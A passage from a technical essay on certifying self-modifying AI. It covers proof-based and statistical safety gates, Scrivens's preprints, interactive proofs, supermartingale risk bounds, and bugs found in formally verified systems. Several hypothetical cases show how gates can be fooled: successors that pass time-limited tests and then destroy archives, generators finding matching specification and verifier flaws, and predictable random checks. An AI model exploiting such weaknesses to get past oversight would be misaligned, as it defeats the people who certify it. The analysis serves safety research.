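The theorems rule out a gate that always finishes and is both sound and complete for all programs. Either soundness or completeness alone is easy to achieve, since a gate that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete. A more useful gate, like the Gödel machine's, accepts a candidate only with a valid proof that it is an improvement. This gate always finishes, and it is sound if its axioms are true, but it isn't complete.

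Moser and colleagues show that, for their score, such a gate misses infinitely many improvements. A program could go through all possible proofs and list every pair of incumbent and candidate that the gate would accept. But no program can list every true improvement, because confirming one requires knowing that the incumbent will never output 1, and if the incumbent runs forever, watching it run can never confirm this. So some improvements are missing from the gate's list. If only finitely many were missing, someone could add them by hand and complete the list, which is impossible.

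A gate that misses infinitely many improvements can still accept nearly everything a competent generator submits, because the generator can choose to write programs whose properties are easy to prove. The theorem doesn't establish what share of the *useful* improvements the gate would miss.

A gate can check candidates exactly if it sets limits in advance. Suppose it runs each program for at most T steps, ignores any later output, and considers only a fixed number of candidates. It can then determine which candidates raise the score computed under these limits. The candidate q no longer works, because it would have to run the whole gate, including the gate's own T-step simulations, within T steps. It runs out of time and scores 0.

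Moser and colleagues extend the result to agents that act in an environment, provided that the number of steps, the possible actions and observations, and the computing time per step are finite, and all probabilities and rewards are computable fractions. The gate then checks exactly by working through every possible history, which may still take far too much computation. With ten possible observations at each of 50 steps, there may be 10^50 histories.

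### Rising scores and falling performance

Exact checking of a limited score doesn't prevent the true score from falling. In the chain of programs mentioned earlier, each modification makes one slow answer fast and ruins another slow answer. A version with six tasks shows the effect on both scores:

| Version | Correct within the time limit | Correct but too slow | Wrong | Measured score | True score |
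|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| After 1 modification | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| After 2 modifications | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| After 3 modifications | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

No program in this chain consults the gate, and nobody is trying to deceive it. Repeating the tests with the same time limit would give the same results, so it wouldn't reveal the loss.

In this example, the loss is bounded. An answer that is correct within the time limit is also correct eventually, so the true score can't fall below the measured score.

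There is no such limit if the score counts the absence of harm. Suppose testers run the archive program on 100 simulated archives for a month and count the archives in which it loses no file. A successor could raise this score from 95 to 100 and then destroy every archive in the second month. Verification over a long horizon usually resembles this case, because the harm can come after any test has ended.

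### Does generality rule out lasting certification?

In the June preprint *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) uses Rice's theorem to argue for a much stronger conclusion, that no system can be both general and certifiably safe through all its later modifications.

The main theorem gives conditions under which no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether an update leaves the program's safety status unchanged. The update rule must give every program a successor whose behaviour depends only on the original's behaviour, and it must turn at least one safe program into an unsafe one. A program that never answers must count as unsafe and have an unsafe successor. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property of keeping the same status. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only a system that has stopped changing what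 it computes can have a lasting certificate, and that such a system is no longer general.

This conclusion does not follow for systems built to be verifiable. If a gate installs only successors with valid proofs of safety, the update rule never turns a safe program into an unsafe one, so the theorem's main assumption is false. Gumbau Mezquita concedes that the theorem need not apply to a system restricted to a small, fixed set of permitted transformations, but thinks this restriction sacrifices some capacity for self-improvement.

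Even where the assumption holds, the theorem is about all programs at once and leaves open what one can prove about a particular chain. For example, call a program safe if it answers every input with a number that isn't negative. Let the update rule add 2 to every answer if the program's answer to the input 0 is even, and otherwise change every answer to −1. This rule makes some safe programs unsafe, such as the one that always answers 1, so the theorem applies. But if the first program always answers 0, the next version always answers 2, the one after that always answers 4, and so on. No two versions compute the same function, yet a one-line induction proves that they are all safe.

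Milawa is a more substantial example. Its checkers change from level to level, and Davis and Myreen's theorem covers every checker it could ever install. Milawa isn't a general AI, but it shows that a system can keep changing and still have lasting certification.

Whether a verifiable system could count as general depends on the definition of generality. Gumbau Mezquita's definition includes unrestricted self-modification, so any system with a strict gate counts as narrow. But a system can restrict its actions without restricting its reasoning. The archive program could use any computation to plan, as long as a small fixed routine carries out all deletions and counts the readable copies before each one. Its carefulness would then depend only on that routine. A rule such as "do nothing that people would regret" is much harder to enforce this way, but that is because the rule is hard to state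 exactly, a problem Rice's theorem doesn't address.

The preprint also proves that a verifier that observes a program on only finitely many inputs, as tests do, can always miss bad behaviour on the others. Gumbau Mezquita extends this result to every verifier that finishes in finite time, but that overlooks verifiers that read the program's code. The argument about P₀, for example, covers an unlimited number of situations by reasoning about finite code.

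The preprint also argues that only another general AI could supervise a general AI, and that the supervisor would need its own supervisor, and so on without end. A proof checker avoids this regress because it can be much simpler than the system that finds the proofs.

No automatic auditor can correctly decide, for every self-modifying program, whether it will stay safe. This matters most to anyone assessing a finished system that nobody designed for verification, such as a large neural network.

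### Finite risk and endless improvement

The theorems above are about worst cases, so a single strange candidate is enough to prove them. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, a March 2026 preprint by Arsenios Scrivens, instead compares how statistical gates and verifiers perform on average. It is the most direct formal comparison of the two so far.

Let δₙ be the probability that the gate accepts the nth proposal if that proposal is unsafe, and tₙ the same probability if it is safe. Scrivens requires the sum of all δₙ to be finite and the sum of all tₙ to be infinite, so that total risk stays limited while the system never stops accepting safe modifications.

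In the model, a statistical gate sees certain measured features of each candidate. The features of safe candidates follow one distribution and those of unsafe candidates another, and both distributions stay the same at every step. They also overlap, so that any region of features that contains some of the safe candidates also contains some of the unsafe ones. It follows that

tₙ ≤ C δₙ^β,

where C and β depend on how much the distributions differ, and β is less than 1. Suppose both are bell curves of equal width whose centres are one standard deviation apart. Then C can be 2.72 and β can be 2/3. A gate that accepts one unsafe candidate in a million can therefore accept at most 0.027% of the safe ones.

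Suppose the gate's risk at the nth modification is 0.01/n², which adds up to about 1.6% over an infinite chain. The inequality then limits tₙ to about 0.126/n^(4/3). These limits add up to 0.45, so the gate would accept, on average, less than one safe modification over the whole chain. Scrivens proves that the total is finite whenever the risk shrinks at least as fast as 1/n^p for some p above 1.

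The theorem exempts risks that shrink more slowly and still have a finite sum, such as those proportional to 1/(n ln² n). Scrivens acknowledges that a statistical gate may then meet both requirements. But another theorem covers every schedule over a fixed number of steps. If N modifications share a total risk B, a gate does best to divide the risk equally. For bell curves whose centres are s standard deviations apart, the largest possible sum of the acceptance rates tₙ is

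N × Φ(Φ⁻¹(B/N) + s),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard bell-curve quantity is below x. For a million modifications with B = 1 and s = 1, the risk per modification is one in a million, which corresponds to a point 4.75 standard deviations below the average. Moving one standard deviation closer gives 3.75 and a probability of about 0.000087. The gate can therefore accept about 87 safe modifications out of a million. Scrivens compares this with 500,000 for a verifier.

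Both figures depend heavily on the inputs. A total risk of 1 is very high, because a gate that faced a million unsafe candidates would have only a 37% chance of stopping them all. With a total risk of 1%, the ceiling falls from 87 to about 2. The verifier's 500,000 is a million multiplied by an assumed acceptance rate of 50%, and the verifier makes no false acceptances because the model defines it as sound. The comparison is therefore between a statistical gate and an ideal verifier, not an actual proof method. The model also counts every accepted safe modification as useful, even if it improves nothing.

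The assumption that the distributions never change is doubtful for a system whose generator also changes. An appendix extends the first theorem to changing distributions, with β = 1 − 1/α for some α > 1. The sum in the proof is finite if p > α/(α − 1), but the preprint gives the condition as p > α. For example, if α = 3, p has to exceed 1.5, not 3. This mistake doesn't affect the main theorem, but peer review might have caught it.

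### More evidence for each candidate

The ceiling of 87 applies to a gate that has a fixed amount of information about each candidate. A gate that collects more evidence gets a better trade-off curve. Scrivens argues that gates that adapt to past results can't escape the ceiling, because adapting only selects a different point on the same curve. This is right for a gate that changes its threshold, but not for one that collects more evidence.

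If a gate averages m independent measurements of each candidate, the distance s between the centres of the two bell curves, in standard deviations, grows by a factor of √m. With 25 measurements, s rises from 1 to 5, and the same formula allows about 597,000 accepted modifications out of a million, more than the 500,000 assumed for the verifier.

A gate can even meet both requirements forever if it gradually takes more measurements. Under the error-budget schedule of Wu and colleagues, with a total risk of 5%, it could accept half of all safe candidates with 4 measurements for the first candidate, 56 for the millionth and 83 for the billionth. The first theorem doesn't rule this out, because it and its extension assume that the difference between the two distributions stays bounded, whereas here it grows without limit. The theorem therefore limits gates with a fixed amount of evidence, not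 statistical testing in general.

The number of measurements needed depends on how much each one reveals. *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (Scrivens, 2026), a companion paper that also appears to be unreviewed, reports separations of only 0.059 to 0.091 standard deviations in three simulated control tasks. With separations that small, reaching s = 5 would take between 3,000 and 7,200 independent measurements per candidate instead of 25. For a fault that shows up once in a million runs, it would take millions. Measuring the same feature of the same code again gives no new information.

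The companion paper tests 18 statistical gates on a simulated robot controller with 240 parameters. One of them, a fixed neural network, accepted 37% of the unsafe candidates and 42% of the safe ones, so it barely distinguished between them. All 18 failed the requirements. This is not very surprising, since a gate with a fixed threshold and a constant error rate must accumulate unlimited risk. Two other gates accepted no unsafe candidates once they could run the full simulations. This result agrees with the argument about evidence, but the same simulations also determined which candidates counted as safe.

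### A verifier for small changes

The verifier in these papers is much more limited than one that checks arbitrary proofs. It uses a Lipschitz constant, a number L such that moving the parameters by a distance d changes the system's behaviour by at most L × d. If the incumbent stays at least m away from any failure, every version within m/L of it must be safe. In Scrivens's robot experiment, the incumbent kept at least 0.326 units away from every obstacle and L was 44.57, so the safe radius was 0.0073. The gate only has to calculate a new version's distance from the incumbent, which took 0.01 milliseconds, compared with 410 milliseconds for a full simulation.

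This radius is very small. The random changes that the statistical gates had to classify were typically about 0.15 long, and the verifier would accept fewer than one in a million of those. When Scrivens made the changes 30 times smaller, the verifier correctly accepted all 500, but since all of them were safe, a gate that accepted everything would have done equally well.

The theorem about statistical gates assumes that safe and unsafe candidates overlap. Close to the incumbent, they don't overlap for a gate that sees all the parameters, as the verifier does, because every version there is safe. The papers therefore mostly compare gates that have different information, rather than comparing testing with proof.

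To move further, the system can test its new version thoroughly and calculate a new safe radius around it. Over ten rounds of a task in which a simulated arm had to avoid obstacles, the margin shrank from 0.046 to 0.001 and the radius from 0.084 to 0.005, and by the end the controller had almost stopped changing. A system can accept any number of modifications and still change very little in total. One of the experiment's five runs produced six false acceptances in 400 checks. A correct Lipschitz constant would have made these impossible, but Scrivens had estimated the constant from samples.

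Scrivens also tested the verifier on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, changing only 147,456 parameters that had been added to it. A version counted as safe if its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stayed below 32.6, twice the value after training. The verifier had an effective acceptance rate of 35.2%, and all 50 versions sampled within the radius were safe. From 50 samples, we can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 6% of such versions are unsafe.

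The claim of zero false acceptances therefore depends on the Lipschitz constant, which was again estimated, this time with a fivefold safety factor. Dividing the margin by this constant gives a radius of about 97, but Scrivens capped the radius at 2.53. Of 100 versions sampled outside the cap, eight were unsafe. If any of these eight was within a distance of 97, the estimated constant was too low. The preprint also gives a formula for a guaranteed constant, but by its own calculations, using that constant would allow only about 3.5 training steps in a model the size of GPT-2.

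The largest test used Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7.6 billion parameters. Over 200 training steps, the distance check approved 158 versions, and the other 42 all passed a full safety test of ten prompts. Scrivens then repeated the training with a stricter test of 50 prompts. Of the 49 versions that needed the full test, 20 failed it, and so did the final model.

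## Probability bounds that are themselves proved

Scrivens compared a statistical gate, which sometimes errs, with a verifier that by definition never does. Designers can also allow a small chance of error and prove an upper bound on it.

Such a proof can involve chance in two ways. The checker may make random choices while it examines a claim that is simply true or false. Or the system may behave randomly, for instance because its disks fail unpredictably, so the claim is about a probability.

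### Random checks of a definite claim

The standard example of a randomised check is testing whether a large number is prime. Nobody could try every divisor of a 300-digit number, but a theorem of Fermat's gives a shortcut. If n is prime and b is any whole number from 1 to n − 1, then b^(n−1) leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by n. Since 2^14 leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 15, we know that 15 isn't prime without having to find a factor.

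A few composite (non-prime) numbers, such as 561 = 3 × 11 × 17, pass this test for every b that shares no factor with them. A stricter test also uses square roots. If n is prime, a number below n whose square leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by n must be 1 or n − 1. 2^280 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 561, but its square root 2^140 leaves 67, which is neither 1 nor 560, so 561 is composite.

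Rabin proved that at least three-quarters of the possible values of b expose any given odd composite number in this way. Such a number therefore passes k random checks with probability at most 1/4^k. Eighteen checks bring this below 5 × 10^−11. Confirming that a program's failure rate is below the same limit would take about 60 billion trials without a failure. Testing a number takes far fewer checks because most values of b expose a composite number, whereas a fault in a program may affect only one input in a trillion.

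Rabin's bound holds even for a number picked by an adversary, so it doesn't require new cases to resemble old ones. As Carlson (2021) stresses in *Provably Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Interactive Proofs*, a number is either prime or not, and the probability describes how often the procedure errs. But the checker must choose b at random after the number is fixed. The composite number 2047 passes even the stricter test for b = 2, so a checker that always used 2 would accept it. If the archive program could make its checker's random choices predictable, the bound would no longer hold.

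### A weak verifier and a stronger prover

In an interactive proof, a checker uses random questions to test a claim made by a party that knows more. Carlson borrows an example from a textbook by Arora and Barak. A colour-blind woman holds two wallets that look the same to her, and a man claims that one is red and the other green. She hides them behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to switch them, and asks him which is which. If the wallets are the same colour, he can only guess, and his chance of being right 20 times in a row is about one in a million. If he is right all 20 times, she can be confident that the colours differ.

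In the formal version, a *prover* with any amount of computing power tries to convince a fast *verifier*. An honest prover can always convince the verifier of a true claim, and no prover can convince it of a false one except with a small probability.

Suppose a storage routine bases each deletion on 300 yes-or-no conditions, and a prover claims that none of the 2^300 combinations makes it delete a last copy unasked. The verifier can check this as follows:

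1. Turn the routine's decision into a polynomial f, an expression built from additions and multiplications, that equals 1 for each bad combination and 0 for the others. The claim is now that f adds up to 0 over all combinations.
2. Ask the prover to leave the first condition open, as a variable, and add up f over the other 299. The result is a polynomial in one variable. Check that its values at 0 and 1 add up to the claimed total.
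3. Pick a random number r and put it in place of the first condition. The prover must now show that the remaining sum equals the value of its polynomial at r, which is a claim of the same kind with 299 conditions.
4. After 300 rounds, no conditions are left open, so calculate f at a single point and compare.

If the original total is wrong, the prover has to send a wrong polynomial to pass the check in step 2. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at most at d points, so a random r almost always leaves the prover with another false claim to defend. This continues until the verifier's own calculation exposes the false claim. The arithmetic uses remainders on division by a large prime. If the prime is about 10^91 and the degree is at most 100, the verifier accepts a wrong total with a probability of at most 300 × 100/10^91, or 3 × 10^−87.

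Shamir proved in 1992 that interactive proofs exist for every yes-or-no problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory. The prover may need an impractical amount of time, as it might with 2^300 combinations, but *doubly efficient* protocols limit the prover's work too. Because the verifier may need far less time than the prover, they could ease the earlier problem that a successor can act no faster than the incumbent can check its proofs. Researchers have begun to build such protocols into verification software. *iSMC* (2026) presents a model checker (a program that examines the possible states of a system) with interactive certification.

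### Carlson's proposal for successive generations of AI

Carlson proposes that people use interactive proofs to verify the first generation of advanced AI, which would then verify the second, and so on, even if each generation is far more capable than its verifier. For each property to be verified, someone would have to find a suitable protocol and a representation that the protocol applies to.

The representation of behaviour is the weak point. In one of Carlson's schemes, every component of an AI's behaviour control system has its own prime number, and each behaviour is represented by the product of the primes on the path to it. For a small robot, 31 stands for the question "Is task ethical?", and the primes on the path to it multiply to 2 × 3 × 3 × 31 = 558. Anyone can check that 558 is divisible by 31, but this shows only that the robot reached the question, not that it answered correctly.

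Another scheme detects forgery by comparing an AI's control program with a stored reference copy. Both programs must have a restricted form in which no path checks the same condition twice. Tests on ordinary inputs might miss a single combination on which the programs differ, but comparing polynomials derived from the programs at random points would almost certainly reveal it. In Carlson's description, the prover evaluates the polynomials. The verifier should evaluate them instead, because a dishonest prover could falsely report equal values. The comparison also can't show that the reference copy was good.

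Carlson concedes that nobody can yet state ethical axioms precisely, and calls the guarantee across generations a "weak proof" because safety has no exact definition. Without exact axioms, the proposal falls back on testing randomly chosen behaviours, which has the same limits as any other sampling. Carlson considers the methods necessary but not sufficient. I doubt they are necessary, since ordinary proofs can do the same job wherever somebody can find and check them.

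### Models that prove their own answers

*Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) applies interactive proofs to machine learning. A *self-proving model* gives an answer and then answers a verifier's questions about it. People write the verifier program for one exactly defined task and prove that it accepts a wrong answer with probability at most s. The model is β-self-proving if it convinces the verifier with probability at least β on inputs from a given source.

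For inputs from that source, the model's answers are correct with probability at least β − s. If β is 0.95 and s is one in a million, the model may fail to convince the verifier on one input in twenty, but the user then knows the answer is unverified.

Amit and colleagues trained a model to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers and prove its answer. One way to prove that 12 is the greatest common divisor of 48 and 180 is to show that 12 divides both and that 4 × 48 − 180 = 12. Any number that divides both 48 and 180 must then divide 12 as well, so no common divisor can be larger than 12.

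The limit s on the chance that the verifier accepts a wrong answer holds for every input and every possible prover, including one with access to the verifier's code, so it also covers models that don't exist yet. Distribution shift or a bad modification may make the verifier reject a successor's answers more often, but it cannot raise that chance above s. If a successor gave a billion answers and all of them were wrong, s = 10^−6 would still allow about a thousand false acceptances. Repeating the protocol independently reduces s exponentially.

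Amit and colleagues also train models by rewarding them when the verifier accepts their output, and report that a closely related method is now common for large language models. This training alone gives no guarantee about later answers. The user gets a guarantee only by running a sound verifier on each answer.

Such verifiers are hard to write for tasks that nobody can define exactly. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) describes self-proving models' reliance on hand-written verifiers as a limitation, and trains its verifiers instead. But a trained verifier may make mistakes, with no proven limit on how often. A person could act as the verifier, but *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that the classical theory of interactive proofs assumes a verifier that executes every check exactly, which a person may not do.

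In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) study calculations that depend on an *oracle*, a source of answers that no formula describes, such as human judgement. They cite a proof that no interactive proof system works for all such calculations. If the result depends on all the oracle's answers being right, the verifier must check every one. Debate, in which two AIs argue opposite sides before a weaker judge, avoids this difficulty, but Chen and colleagues object that it needs two equally able AIs, one of which tells the truth.

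Their own protocols use a single prover and work when the oracle has a simple algebraic form or when the calculation is *robust*, meaning its result stays the same even if a small share of the oracle's answers change. If the review of a long contract involves 100,000 human judgements and tolerates errors in 1% of them, the number of judgements to check scales with 1/0.01 = 100 rather than with 100,000. But decisions that could be catastrophic are not robust in this sense, because a single wrong judgement about the last copy of a file loses the file.

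### A danger score that does not rise on average

In 2013, Steinhardt proposed using a supermartingale to bound the risk from systems that behave randomly. A supermartingale is a quantity that never rises on average, so any step towards failure is balanced in probability by a step away. The risk could then stay small over a very long horizon, even if every step is uncertain.

Another participant asked which random quantity he had in mind, and Fallenstein gave an example. A civilisation controls a share X of the universe's resources, between 0 and 1, and is lost for good if X reaches 0. Suppose its strategy ensures that X never falls on average. Since X is at most 1, its average can't exceed the probability that X is above 0. A civilisation that starts with 99% of the resources therefore has at least a 99% chance of surviving to any later time. For an AI, X would be some measure of quality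 that reaches 0 exactly when a catastrophe occurs. Steinhardt added that X is, strictly speaking, a submartingale, and that a supermartingale would use 1 for failure and 0 for success.

The general result is Ville's inequality, which statistical gates also use when they measure evidence by betting. If a supermartingale M starts at M₀ and never becomes negative, then for any positive level c

P(M ever reaches c) ≤ M₀/c.

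The bound follows from freezing M at the moment it first reaches c. The frozen quantity doesn't rise on average either, so its average never exceeds M₀. If q is the probability that M has reached c by a given time, the average at that time is at least qc, so q is at most M₀/c. The argument works for any time, so the bound covers an unlimited future.

For example, suppose a system starts 20 steps away from failure. Each step takes it one closer with probability 1/3 and one further away with probability 2/3. If D is the present distance, let M = 2^(−D), which is 1 at failure. The expected value of M after the next step is

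(1/3) × 2^(−D+1) + (2/3) × 2^(−D−1) = 2^(−D),

so M is a supermartingale. By Ville's inequality, the chance of ever failing is at most 2^(−20), about one in a million. In this case that is also the exact chance. A third of all steps go the wrong way, but the distance grows by a third of a step on average, so failure becomes less and less likely.

The result depends heavily on the probability of a step towards failure:

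| Probability of a step towards failure | Chance of ever failing |
|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1 in a million |
| 0.40 | 0.03% |
| 0.45 | 1.8% |
| 0.49 | 45% |
| 0.50 | certain |

Testers can measure this probability easily because such steps are common. If a third of 10,000 observed steps go towards failure, testers can use Hoeffding's inequality to conclude, with over 99.99999% confidence, that the probability is below 0.364. The chance of ever failing is then at most about one in 70,000. To show this with 95% confidence by direct testing, they would need some 210,000 infinitely long runs without a failure.

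The calculation assumes that each step changes the distance by exactly one and that the probabilities never get worse. If each step instead had a one-in-a-million chance of leading straight to failure, the system would be at least 63% likely to fail within a million steps, yet there would be a 99% chance that none of the 10,000 observed steps included such a jump. In the archive program, the twelfth modification weakened the gate, but a score based on lost files would not have changed at that step.

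Fallenstein thought that Steinhardt's idea mostly restated the goal, a positive probability of never failing. A short argument supports her. Suppose the risks at successive modifications are at most p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on, and these limits sum to less than 1. Let the danger score be the sum of the limits still to come, or 1 after a failure. This score is a supermartingale, so finding such a score may be no easier than bounding the risks.

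Steinhardt replied that a restatement can be valuable if it suggests new approaches. For example, a system might accept a risk only if it expects to learn something that reduces later risks by at least as much. It would have a score that combines the danger to humanity with what the system knows about the world and about human wishes, and it would take only actions that don't raise this score on average.

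Another participant, working on the logical approach, asked where the underlying probabilities would come from. The participant argued that statistical testing could supply them only if the cases were i.i.d., because otherwise every change of context would break the guarantee. Steinhardt answered that some statistical tests don't need that assumption, though they rely on other assumptions.

The system's own beliefs can't supply what is missing. By the rules of probability, an agent's present estimate of its chance of ever failing equals the average of the estimates it expects to hold later, so by its own reckoning the estimate is a supermartingale whatever it believes. An archive program that counts index entries as copies could keep calculating a zero risk of failure while it deletes the last real copies. Steinhardt did require probabilities that we have reason to think are well calibrated,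 and meeting that requirement is nearly all of the difficulty.

### Barrier certificates in control theory

Control engineers can often meet this requirement because they have equations for the machines they study. In the 2000s, Prajna, Jadbabaie and colleagues developed *barrier certificates*. For a system subject to random disturbances, a barrier certificate is a function B that assigns every state a nonnegative number. B is at most γ at every starting state and at least 1 at every unsafe state, and its expected value after a step never exceeds its present value. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the system ever reaches an unsafe state is then at most γ. In the example above, B is 2^(−D) and γ is 2^(−20). If the equations and B are polynomials, a computer can often search for B and prove algebraically that it meets these conditions.

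In work published in 2022 and 2023, Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues trained neural networks to act as supermartingales for systems that other neural networks control. Training produces only a candidate, so a separate program has to verify it by dividing the possible states into small cells, checking the supermartingale condition at one point in each, and using a Lipschitz constant to extend the result to the whole cell. Where the check fails, training continues with those states added to the training data.

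Their test systems, such as a pendulum balanced upright, had only two state variables. With a thousand divisions per variable, two variables give a million cells and ten give 10^30. The weights of a large language model alone number in the billions. The method also assumes that the equations and the distribution of the disturbances are known, and nobody has comparable equations for the people and computers around a language model. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) calls the design of AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees an open problem.

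Even simple machines may have no useful bound on risk over an unlimited future. If a gust strong enough to overturn a drone has the same small chance every second, one will come eventually. For a finite number of steps T, engineers can let the expected value of B rise by up to c at each step, which limits the total risk to γ + cT. With γ = 10^−6 and c = 10^−9, the limit is about 0.1% for a million steps but exceeds 100% for a billion. Steinhardt had worked on finite-time bounds of this kind with Russ Tedrake before the 2013 exchange.

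### What a self-modifying AI would need

A self-modifying AI can replace the program that a certificate describes. A bound on the probability of failure across a whole chain of versions therefore needs a danger score that applies to every version, including its gate, which decides whether to install a successor. The score must reach 1 whenever a failure occurs. The gate would install a successor only with a proof that the score will not rise on average, either during the replacement or while the successor runs. The bound would then hold whatever successor the generator proposed.

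Such a bound can be proved for part of the archive program's task. Suppose each disk fails with a probability of at most 1 in 10,000 per day, independently of the others, and the program restores lost copies overnight. If each file has three copies on different disks, the probability of losing all three copies of a given file in one day is at most 10^−12. For a million files, the probability of losing any file is at most one in a million per day, or about 0.04% per year. If the number of copies stays at three, this bound rises to about 37% over a thousand years.

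Now suppose the gate requires a proof that every successor will add one more copy of each file each year, on another disk, and never remove a copy unless asked. Each additional copy divides the daily risk by 10,000. The first year still contributes about 0.04%, but all later years together add only about a ten-thousandth of that. The total stays below 0.04% forever, provided that the company can keep buying disks and the number of files does not grow. Everything else about the program may change, because the proof covers the number of copies and the probabilities concern only the disks. Nobody has found a score that a gate could calculate for a requirement such as "do what the designers intended".

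## What proofs and tests both take for granted

The proof that the archive program will almost never lose a file assumes that disks fail independently. Suppose all the disks are in one building, and every day there is a 1 in 100,000 chance of a fire that destroys them all. The company then has about a 97% chance of losing its whole archive within a thousand years, although the proof put the risk below 0.04% forever. Adding a copy each year doesn't help, because the proof doesn't require the new disk to be in a different building. The proof is still valid, but its *world model*, the description of the surroundings in which the program runs, is wrong.

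Three other mistakes can make a proof misleading even though a proof checker has accepted it. The specification may differ from what people wanted. If it defines "readable" as the disk returning every byte of a file, an encrypted file still counts as readable after the only person who knew the password has died. The checker may have a bug and accept an invalid proof. The hardware may not execute the program as the proof assumes, for instance because a faulty processor counts two copies where there is only one.

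### A doubt that better proofs cannot remove

Let a be the probability that at least one of these shared assumptions is false, and let r be an upper bound on the risk over the whole chain of modifications if they are all true. Then

P(failure) ≤ a + (1 − a)r.

Suppose a is 1%, and each modification adds an independent risk of one in a trillion, perhaps from random memory errors:

| Number of modifications | Bound if the assumptions are certain | Bound with a 1% doubt |
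|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000000001% | 1.0000000001% |
| 1 million | 0.0001% | 1.0001% |
| 1 billion | 0.1% | 1.1% |

Like the doubt about axioms in Yudkowsky's argument, this doubt doesn't grow as the chain gets longer. But it keeps the bound above 1% even for a single modification. Making r a thousand times smaller barely lowers the bound, while halving a nearly halves it. The true risk may be lower than the bound, since a false assumption doesn't always cause a failure.

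The doubt stays constant only if it concerns something fixed, such as the axioms of arithmetic or the code of a checker that no modification can touch. A world model may be right when the designers write it and wrong ten years later. If the chance that some change makes it wrong is 1% each year, the chance that this happens within a century is 63%. Distribution shift makes test results less reliable in the same way, as the system's inputs come to differ from those it was tested on.

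### Bugs in verified systems

How often such assumptions fail in practice is an empirical question, and Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, investigated it for three research prototypes called IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. In a distributed system of this kind, several computers hold copies of the same data and follow a *protocol*, a set of rules for keeping the copies consistent. The developers had machine-checked proofs that their programs were correct. In more than eight months of reading code and testing, Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs:

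| Where the bug was | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified code that connects the program to the network and disks | 11 | A server erased its old backup before the new one was safely on disk |
| Specification | 2 | Nothing required the server to carry out each request only once |
| Verification tools | 3 | A tool reported success after the theorem prover had crashed |

Researchers found no protocol bugs in the verified systems, although they looked for them specifically. A single year of bug reports for four widely used unverified systems included 12 protocol bugs. The two groups aren't directly comparable, because the unverified systems are much larger and have far more users, but the difference suggests that the proofs prevented bugs in the parts they covered.

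Most of the bugs came from false assumptions about the environment. Verdi's server was written as if one read from the network would always return a whole request, and it crashed when a read returned only part of one. When the server restarted after a crash, it treated a backup file it couldn't open as missing. A temporary memory shortage could therefore make it answer as if its earlier work had never happened.

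The specification bug in IronFleet is more worrying for a gate. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of the program to stop it discarding duplicate requests, and it still passed verification. IronFleet's developers didn't consider this a bug, because they understood the promised property differently. A generator looking for faster programs might well remove the same feature, and a gate with this specification would accept the result.

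The worst bug in the tools made the verifier approve every program, even one that asserted a plain falsehood. The program that ran the verifier stopped reading the output after the first summary, which listed no errors, and missed the next line, which showed that the prover had crashed. The prover in IronFleet's own package crashed whenever it started, because it came with incompatible libraries.

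Fonseca and colleagues point out that a verified component can fail only if the programmer introduces a bug and the specification or the verifier has a flaw that hides that particular bug. Careful people would make two matching mistakes only by coincidence, but a generator that keeps submitting programs until one passes would tend to find such a match. A failure rate measured on human programmers may therefore be too low for a self-modifying system.

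One precaution that takes little effort is to test the verifier on programs it should reject. The designers of the archive program could regularly submit a storage routine that deletes last copies, and halt all modifications if the verifier accepts it. Fonseca and colleagues built a toolkit that combines such checks with tests of the unverified code, and it detected 13 of the 16 bugs. Three prototypes are a small sample, and nobody knows how many bugs the researchers missed.

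### Processors that miscalculate

A proof about a program normally assumes a deterministic processor, which always gives the same correct result for the same instruction and data. Davis and Myreen's theorem about Milawa, for example, applies to a mathematical model of an x86 processor. Real processors sometimes return a wrong result without any error signal, which engineers call *silent data corruption*.

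Silent data corruption is more common than engineers used to assume. According to *Detecting silent data corruptions in the wild* (2022), earlier studies that simulated faults assumed it affected about one in a million devices, but Meta found it in about one in a thousand. Meta attributed its rate to more basic problems with the silicon than the bit flips that cosmic rays can cause in any chip. VentureBeat's *How Meta detects and mitigates silent errors* describes a case in which a processor gave 0 as the answer to a simple calculation in a database, rows went missing, and the company lost data. *Understanding Silent Data Corruptions in a Large Production CPU Population* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a study of more than a million processors, also lists data loss among the effects and reports that traditional techniques don't detect these faults effectively.

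The effect on a long chain depends on whether the gate keeps using the same processor. Suppose one processor in a thousand is faulty, a faulty one turns a rejection into an acceptance once in a million checks, and one proposal in a hundred is bad. Only the first figure comes from measurements. If the gate picks a processor at random for each modification, the risk of accepting a bad proposal is 10^−3 × 10^−6 × 10^−2 = 10^−11 each time, which adds up to about 1% over a billion modifications. If it always uses the same processor, the total risk is at most 0.1%, the chance that this processor is faulty, no matter how many modifications it checks.

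Requiring two processors to agree is better still, and usually practical, because checking a proof takes much less computation than searching for one. If the processors' faults are independent, the risk falls to 10^−20 per modification, or one in a hundred billion over the whole chain. But two chips from the same production line may have the same defect. The accepted program also has to run on a processor, and a storage routine with a perfect proof can still delete the last copy of some data if that processor miscounts.

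### Why "do no harm" is hard to specify

The specification bugs in IronFleet and Chapar concerned properties that computer scientists had studied for decades. Everyday goals are much harder to state exactly. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) explains that specifying "never cause harm" requires formal definitions of both harm and causation. Theoretical proposals exist for each, but neither is easy to define in general.

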